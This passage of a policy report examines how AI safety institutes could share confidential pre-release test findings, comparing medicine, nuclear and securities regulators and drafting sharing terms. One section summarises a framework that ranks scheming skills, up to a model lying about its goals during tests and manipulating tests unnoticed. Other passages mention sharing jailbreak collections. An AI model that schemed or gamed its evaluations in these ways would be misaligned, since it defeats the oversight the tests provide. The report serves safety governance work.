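The British regulator lists 29 approvals through the project between May 2021 and June 2026. The FDA wants an authorisation letter even for type C, where the drug is already on sale in the United States. Institutes that assume a developer's interest in confidentiality ends when its model launches would be less careful than the FDA.

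Companies have good reason to sign, because a joint review may let them sell the drug sooner in several countries. They can also choose which agencies to include. Separately, the FDA asked companies with applications under an American HIV programme for permission to share trade secrets from all of those applications with the World Health Organization. An AI developer could give an institute similar general consent before testing began.

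Companies' consent may not be enough if governments distrust each other. Pink Sheet's *Project Orbis Nears 30 Approvals In Oncology; Could China Be Added?* reported that drug companies were very interested in adding China to Project Orbis, but that tensions between the two governments might have put this on hold indefinitely.

### What happens after a breach

FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023) is a staff manual for cases where FDA or a foreign government fails to protect the other's information. It covers hacking and accidents as well as deliberate leaks. Sharing information with a part of a foreign government that has not signed a commitment also counts as a breach.

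A foreign agency that discovers a breach of confidentiality should tell the FDA within one day. The FDA then decides whether to stop sharing with that agency during the investigation, asks that the unauthorised recipient destroy or return the material, and makes sure the affected company finds out. It can also propose ending the confidentiality commitment. The company may sue the FDA and its staff for damages if they disclosed the information improperly, and American officials can face criminal charges. The FDA records each counterpart's standing as "Positive", "Previous Disclosures" or "Not Sharing".

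The manual resembles the Rule in one respect. When a foreign agency tells a company that it has leaked the company's secrets, the agency should take the blame as an organisation and avoid naming the employee responsible or the people who received the information.

The manual names no actual cases, so outsiders cannot tell how often counterparts break their commitments. In the best-known failure at either agency, hackers stole documents about the Pfizer and BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine from the EMA, which was still assessing it. The EMA disclosed the cyberattack in December 2020. Some of the documents appeared online the following month, and the EMA said that some of these had been altered in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

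### Peer review among nuclear operators

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) lacks the FDA's legal power. The industry founded it in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, because it could no longer let plants operate in isolation, the association's then chief executive said in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes*. Its members are the companies that run nuclear power stations, including every commercial operator. The IAEA's *Operators* notes that WANO is not a regulator and has no direct ties to governments.

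In a World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) peer review, experienced staff from other operators visit a plant, watch people work and compare what they see with WANO's performance standards. They then tell the managers where the plant falls short. The reviews began as a voluntary pilot in 1991, and members now have to accept them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Everyone involved in a WANO review keeps the results confidential. The reviewers and the managers know each other's identities, so the confidentiality protects the findings rather than the participants' identities. The operator uses the results to make its own plant safer. WANO does not seem to publish penalties for leaking a review, and it cannot fine anyone. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, Peter Prozesky, who then led WANO, called peer pressure and collective responsibility "a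 huge part" of what makes it work.

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Before then, WANO aimed to review each unit at least once every six years. Afterwards it moved towards a review every four years with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. It also reviews companies' headquarters to see how decisions there affect safety at the plants. More recently, WANO started collecting quarterly data on about 60 indicators from its members' 400 or more units. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* describes the data as mostly leading information, such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing. A plant that declines soon after a review should therefore attract attention before the next one.

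The main objection to the system is that, even after these changes, the public cannot read a plant's review. People who live near a reactor cannot find out what the visitors criticised or whether the operator acted on it. Prozesky could say that reviews were on schedule, but outsiders cannot infer the results from that. Fukushima's operator, Tepco, was also a WANO member, and without the reviews outsiders cannot judge whether earlier visitors missed the plant's weaknesses or Tepco ignored their advice.

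WANO's defenders can answer that secrecy encourages candour, since an operator that expected its review to appear in the newspaper would probably hide more from the reviewers. National regulators also protect the public by inspecting the same plants, and they can shut them down. That makes secret peer review easier to accept for a reactor than it would be for an AI model that no regulator has to approve.

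### Requests between securities regulators

Securities regulators police stock and bond markets, where a fraudster can easily trade in one country and keep the money in another. In 2002 their global body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), created a multilateral memorandum under which regulators help each other investigate.

A regulator that suspects insider dealing writes to a counterpart abroad, sets out the facts and explains why it wants certain records. The counterpart uses its own legal powers to get the records from banks and brokers. It can refuse on limited grounds, such as national law or the public interest. The memorandum also encourages signatories to share useful information without being asked, as A would by telling its counterparts about M.

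The regulator that receives the records may use them for the purpose stated in its request and for related enforcement, including court cases and criminal prosecutions. Any other use needs the consent of the regulator that supplied them. The receiving regulator must otherwise keep the records confidential. If it gets a legally enforceable demand for them, it must notify the supplying regulator before complying and raise any appropriate legal objections. Each regulator knows who the other is because one wrote to the other to request the records. The memorandum is not legally binding, but its signatories can put pressure on one that does not comply and, as a last resort, suspend or expel it.

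Regulators must pass a legal check before they can sign. DerivSource reports that IOSCO put South Korea and Uruguay on a separate list, Appendix B, because their laws did not give them all the necessary powers. It accepted both as full signatories after they changed those laws. IOSCO says a regulator must sign to qualify for full membership, which lets it insist on the check. The Network has not published any test of whether its members' laws allow them to keep a finding secret.

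After ten years, the memorandum had 86 signatories covering more than 94% of the world's securities markets, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*, which also reports 520 requests for 2006. Investment Executive's *IOSCO fight against financial misconduct gains another ally* reports that it later reached 100 signatories out of 125 eligible members. In 2017, IOSCO approved an enhanced version that adds powers over audit papers, telephone and internet records, and compulsory interviews. The original remains in force for anyone who wants to use it, according to *IOSCO EMMOU* by the SFC, Hong Kong's regulator. The Asset reports that the enhanced version had 30 signatories, including Kenya's regulator, by the end of IOSCO's annual meeting in Doha.

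### Do these bodies name the source and restrict the content?

| | Medicines | Nuclear | Securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive a finding? | Agencies that have signed a commitment | The operator of the plant | The regulator that asked, or one that the supplier chooses to tell |
| Do recipients know the source? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What may they use it for? | Regulation; only civil regulation for trade secrets from inspections | Making the plant safer | The purpose of the request and related enforcement |
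| What happens on a breach? | The supplier may stop sharing; officials may face lawsuits or charges | Mainly loss of standing among peers | Pressure, suspension or expulsion |
| What failures are on the public record? | The theft from the EMA in 2020 | Accidents at members' plants, but not the reviews before them | No public tally of leaks |

The hypothesis fits medicines and securities well. In both fields, recipients know which authority supplied the information, and they need consent from that authority, or sometimes from the company, before they publish it.

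The nuclear case supports the hypothesis less strongly. WANO's reviews are confidential and nobody hides the source, but hardly anyone outside the plant receives them, so the question of whether to name the source to a wider group barely arises.

Regulators seem to name the organisation behind an official finding but sometimes protect the individual behind an admission. NASA, for example, runs a system for the US aviation authority in which pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems, including their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. This is close to the Rule, and it suits people who fear punishment for speaking. The FDA's manual similarly protects a careless employee by keeping their name out of a letter.

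These three arrangements are a small sample, and they are among the most formal and best documented. Regulators may well share impressions informally under the Rule and leave no record. The evidence here covers how they share findings they expect others to act on.

### Where the comparison with AI institutes breaks down

The FDA and the securities regulators can require companies to provide information. A drug company that refuses to give the FDA its data cannot sell the drug in the United States, so the FDA can share a safety concern without the company's consent and still expect the company to submit its next product. If A shared a concern without D's consent, D might never give A access to another unreleased model. Of the Network's members, the EU's AI Office comes closest to the FDA's position.

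The difference also affects whether companies will consent. A drug company signs an Orbis letter because it wants permission to sell in each country. D can launch M in most countries without anyone's approval, so it gains much less from letting A tell nine governments about a broken safeguard. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that regulators might eventually use independent tests to decide whether companies may release high-risk models. A developer would then have a reason to sign something like an Orbis letter.

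The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) gets companies to reveal their weaknesses even though it has no legal powers. But the operators it reviews are its own members, and each has a reason to care about the others' safety because an accident at one plant damages the whole industry. The AI equivalent would be a club of developers that tested each other's models, not a network of governments.

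Drug regulators also have more settled methods. Two agencies that receive the same trial data can analyse it separately and argue about what it shows, whereas A's counterparts would get a score from a test they could not repeat. Belfield wrote in 2024 that institutes and standards bodies were still developing the details of their tests. The conflicting scores in the Network's first joint exercise show how much those details can matter.

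Trust also took time to build. Fourteen years passed between the first EU–US confidentiality arrangement for medicines and the one that allowed full inspection reports. By comparison, the Network has existed for two years. Belfield notes that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades, though he expects AI institutions to develop step by step. Some steps are quick once a government has the right laws. The FDA planned to use the EU commitment as a template for its agreements with individual countries, and South Korea's securities regulator got full status through a change in the law, without waiting for its counterparts to know it better.

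When a drug company's manufacturing secrets leak, the company suffers most, and the FDA can ask the recipient to destroy the copies. Destroying copies would not help if an attacker had already read about M's failed safeguard, so A has more reason than the FDA to limit how many people receive the details.

But institutes might have to warn more kinds of organisation than drug regulators do. A drug regulator can usually act on a safety problem itself by restricting the drug. B cannot block M, and the people who could protect B's country work at the cyber agency, hospitals and companies. Under the FDA's terms, as under TLP:AMBER, B would need permission before telling them.

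## Terms under which institutes could share results

Institute A and its counterparts could agree on such permissions before anyone has a finding to share. They would not need the same terms for everything they tell each other, because an account of how M's safeguard fails might put people in danger, while a discussion of how to count a successful attack does not.

### A rule for each part of the exchange

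| Part of the exchange | Example | Suitable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Methods in general | When should a test run stop? | The Rule alone, or on the record |
| Interpretation | Are ten runs enough? Will D repair the safeguard? | The Rule, plus a limit on repeating the content |
| Results | M's name and launch date, 8 of 10 runs, $170 | A's name attached, named recipients, permitted uses |
| Safeguard weakness | How the safeguard fails | D first, then only people who can act on it |

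The members already publish much of what they learn about methods. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* links to the public reports of their second and third joint exercises. The Rule would still help an official who wants to admit that her own institute's last test was faulty. But A should treat the tasks in a private test like the test's results, not like methods.

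When members discuss what a result means, they need to limit what participants can repeat, as well as apply the Rule. But a strict TLP:RED label would stop an official from telling even her own director, who may have to decide what to do. The members could let each participant report the conclusions, without names, to one superior she identifies beforehand.

A should tell D about the failed safeguard first, since only D can repair it. Institutes already work closely with developers on such problems; Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's daily contact with its partners during critical phases. Most of A's counterparts need to know that a safeguard fails, how serious the failure is and whether D is fixing it. The exact steps to reproduce the failure would help only a counterpart that can retest M or check other models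 for the same fault.

### Warnings by zone

The most detailed proposal for sharing information before release comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) object that developers often disclose a dangerous capability only at launch. They want warnings to begin earlier, with the simpler skills that the capability depends on. In their analogy, a burglar cannot open a vault without understanding locks, and cannot work on a lock without good hand-eye coordination.

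They place these "precursory capabilities" on a gradient of zones that ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A model enters a zone when tests show that it has a skill belonging there. Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own:

- In an early zone, the model can reason that oversight measures might apply to it.
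- Further along, it can reason that it is less likely to achieve its goal if others discover it.
- Later, it can lie about its goals or abilities during tests, at first under ordinary oversight and then under strong oversight.
- At the red line, it can manipulate tests without anyone noticing.

In every zone, the developer tells its national institute as soon as tests reveal the skill, and that institute alerts any institute abroad that can keep the information secure. As a model approaches the red line, institutes would protect the information more strictly, if necessary by classifying it and dealing only with security-cleared staff at the developer.

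Pistillo and Stix also borrow two devices from intelligence work. A marking such as "REL TO AISI" would show that cleared staff at any institute may see the information if they need it. A "tearline" marks off the part of a secret report that partners may see, which gives the substance but leaves out sensitive sources and methods. They note as a precedent that the British institute shared its test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart under their governments' 2024 memorandum.

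The zones would help A decide how carefully to protect M's score, but they have no numerical boundaries, so two institutes could disagree about where to place a model that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The gradient also ranks capabilities but not the strength of safeguards, so A would need a separate rule for its second result, the failed safeguard.

### The security agenda and the developers' agreement

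Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would do most to secure AI. Better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They favour a dedicated organisation like the information-sharing centres that banks, hospitals and energy companies use to warn each other of attacks.

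Gekker and colleagues describe a centre through which AI labs, other companies and governments could exchange information. The centre would define what members may share and enforce its handling rules. Access tiers would determine who sees what, though Gekker and colleagues leave the design of the tiers to others. Recipients could use the information only to reduce risks. The centre would send out early warnings even if they were incomplete. It would also need strong computer security, because an intruder could steal every member's secrets. An institute could adopt the same principles for test results on an unreleased model.

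Some developers already have a working agreement. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to access a model without authorisation; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Both of A's results would fit these categories. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only member firms take part. The Forum has since said it is exploring how to share with governments.

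The agreement limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems. None would let a company use a rival's weakness to win customers.

In the first year, members of the Frontier Model Forum exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* says this helped them make their models safer, but it gives no figures, and the Forum has an interest in reporting success.

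The developers, like the regulators in other fields, have concentrated on restricting the content and its use, and the agreement does not seem to rely on hiding the source. The Forum has not published the text, and its descriptions mention confidentiality but not whether recipients learn which firm reported a flaw. Even if they do not, each recipient can narrow the source to five other firms.

### Testing a model without seeing it

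B might not need A's finding if it could test M itself without receiving a copy. A secure enclave could make that possible. This is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

1. They agree to work together, and one of them rents a computer with an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
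2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check that this is the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions. No code runs until both approve it. Either side can black out secret parts of its code, but those parts can then use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test, gives the evaluator the overall scores and shuts down.

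The British institute and Anthropic tried an earlier version in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In place of their real secrets, they used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the two sides took about 28 minutes to agree on the test and run it, even with everyone on the same call, and that only 71 seconds of this was computing time. Both sides could check a shared log of every action. The trial showed that two organisations could approve such a test together, though it involved no real secrets.

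In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and Singapore's institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Singapore's questions concerned content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

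Trask and colleagues explain that a cloud provider and a chip maker could still defeat the protection by working together. Google owned both the model and the cloud service in this test, so an evaluator who distrusted Google had to rely on the chip maker.

If D agreed, an enclave could let B test M before launch without learning A's method. But the pilots used written questions, and a simulated company network is much more complicated. B would also want the transcripts so that it could understand a score. An enclave would do little to settle a dispute like the one in September 2026, because protecting a model from theft would not satisfy a government that wants to test first.

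B might also use an enclave to ask whether M had ever succeeded while defenders were watching the network, and receive a yes or no without seeing A's logs. This resembles a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Nobody appears to have queried an institute's results this way. CAISI may be well placed to try, because its parent agency, NIST, collaborates with OpenMined on research into secure evaluations.

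### Draft terms

Until enclaves can do more, the institutes will depend on written terms. These eight would cover the example finding:

1. A sends the finding only to people it has named at each institute.
2. A puts its own name and the label TLP:AMBER on every page. The named people may also tell their national cyber agency, but nobody else.
3. Recipients may use the finding to prepare tests, protect systems and ask D about repairs. They need A's consent to use it for anything else, including enforcement or helping a competitor of D.
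4. A recipient who wants to tell anyone else asks A, which replies within 24 hours. If a court or a member of the public demands the finding, the recipient tells A before responding.
5. The limits on M's name, launch date and score end when D releases M. The limits on the test method end when A retires the test, and those on the failed safeguard end when A confirms that D has repaired it.
6. If waiting for A's reply would probably expose people to serious harm, a recipient may warn those who can prevent it. She tells them only what they need to know and informs A at the same time.
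7. Each institute records who has seen the finding and when, and gives A the record on request.
8. An institute that breaks these terms receives no more findings until the other members agree to resume. A tells D about the breach.

D should agree to the terms when it gives A access to M. Its consent would also reduce the legal risk for an American institute. But the terms cannot override freedom-of-information laws, and developers will want to know what those laws might expose. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asked Congress for clearer guidance on when agencies might have to disclose information that companies give them voluntarily. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, so the request probably reflects its members' concerns.

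The limit on enforcement would be hardest for the EU's AI Office to accept, because it is also a regulator. Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between the staff who do the Office's institute work and the rest of the Office. That would reassure D, but European officials might find it absurd to know about a broken safeguard and not be able to tell the colleagues who enforce the law. A could make the arrangement more acceptable by promising to answer any request to use the finding for enforcement within the same 24 hours.

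The exception for danger is the easiest term to abuse, because the recipient judges the danger herself. But without it, an official might have to keep quiet while attackers shut down a hospital. Most officials would break the terms in that situation, so it is better to tell them in advance how much they may disclose.

### From discovery to release

The table assumes that the institutes and D have accepted the terms before A starts its tests.

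| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A discovers both problems and tells D. |
| 1–2 | D checks A's two-page summary. It can correct mistakes but has already consented to the sharing. |
| 3 | A sends the first page to all nine counterparts. It gives M's name, launch date, score and cost, and says that a safeguard fails. Three counterparts that can help test a repair also get the second page, which explains how. |
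| 4 | The ten institutes meet. A presents its results under its own name, and the members then discuss them under the Rule with the extra limit on content. |
| 5 | B briefs its cyber agency and asks A whether it may warn hospitals. |
| 6 | A agrees to a warning that leaves out M's name. |
| 10 | A finishes 20 more runs, which cost about $3,400, and M succeeds in 16 of them. A sends everyone the new total. |
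| 14 | D says that it has repaired the safeguard, and A tests it again. |
| 16 | A tells its counterparts whether the repair works. |
| 21 | D releases M, and the limits on its name, launch date and score end. |

The extra runs would bring the total to 24 successes in 30. The success rate would stay the same, but the 95% confidence interval would narrow from 49–94% to about 63–90%. By then, counterparts would have had the first result for a week. Waiting for the better estimate would have delayed their preparations by that week, though even the lower end of the first interval was high enough to justify starting them.

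If the repair fails and D releases M anyway, B may tell the public that M has an unrepaired weakness, because the first page is no longer secret. Only the page's mention of the safeguard is still restricted, and A can clear that within a day. The explanation of how the safeguard fails stays restricted. If criminals start to exploit the weakness, the exception lets B tell hospitals what to look for without waiting for A.

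Suppose instead that a newspaper prints the first page on day 8. The access records would show who had seen the page but not who had leaked it. A might have a strong suspicion but too little evidence to persuade the other members to act.

### Speed, smaller members and changes of mind

Standing terms need only one negotiation, after which A fills in the names and dates for each finding. Drug regulators work in much the same way. Standing terms would answer officials who object that negotiation takes too long when developers release new models every few months. The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year before they signed. Ten governments could easily take longer, so separate talks for each finding would be impractical.

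Two or three institutes could also start without the rest. Meserole argues that building on trusted relationships is faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Standing terms require D to consent before it knows what A will find, so some developers will refuse, and A will have to ask them for consent each time.

Smaller members complain instead that tiers will shut them out. In the example, six of the nine counterparts never see the second page. If the well-funded members decide who gets it, the same six will probably miss out every time and never gain the experience that might qualify them. The terms reduce this problem by giving everyone the first page, which is enough to warn a cyber agency. Access to the second should depend on published requirements for security and staff that any member can meet, with help from the others if necessary. Richer members should have to meet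 the same requirements. In October 2026, the British AI Security Institute published an update on security changes to its own evaluations and the work that remained.

Enclaves may help smaller members too. Singapore's institute tested a proprietary model on matters specific to Singapore without having to guard a copy of it. But each test needs the developer's cooperation, which a small country may find hard to get. The smaller members would therefore still know less than the others and could reasonably ask for the first page to include as much information as safety allows.

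The hardest objection is that written terms cannot bind a government that changes its mind. A new minister can order her institute to stop sharing, or to use A's finding against a foreign competitor. The events of September and October 2026 showed how quickly a government can close access and reopen it. Gekker and colleagues warn that partnerships between governments and companies are vulnerable to changes in leadership, and recommend governance rules and funding commitments that can outlast an administration.

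Governments make firmer promises about classified information. Pistillo and Stix point to the EU's agreements with the United States and the United Kingdom, which require each side to protect the other's secrets roughly as well as the owner does. The institutes could use such agreements for the second page, but not every pair of members has one, and staff without security clearance could not read the page. The terms could also require a month's notice before a member withdraws, and keep the old limits on anything it has already received. But a government could break any of these promises, even one made in a treaty, so A should never send a counterpart details that would do unacceptable harm if that country's next government decided to use them.
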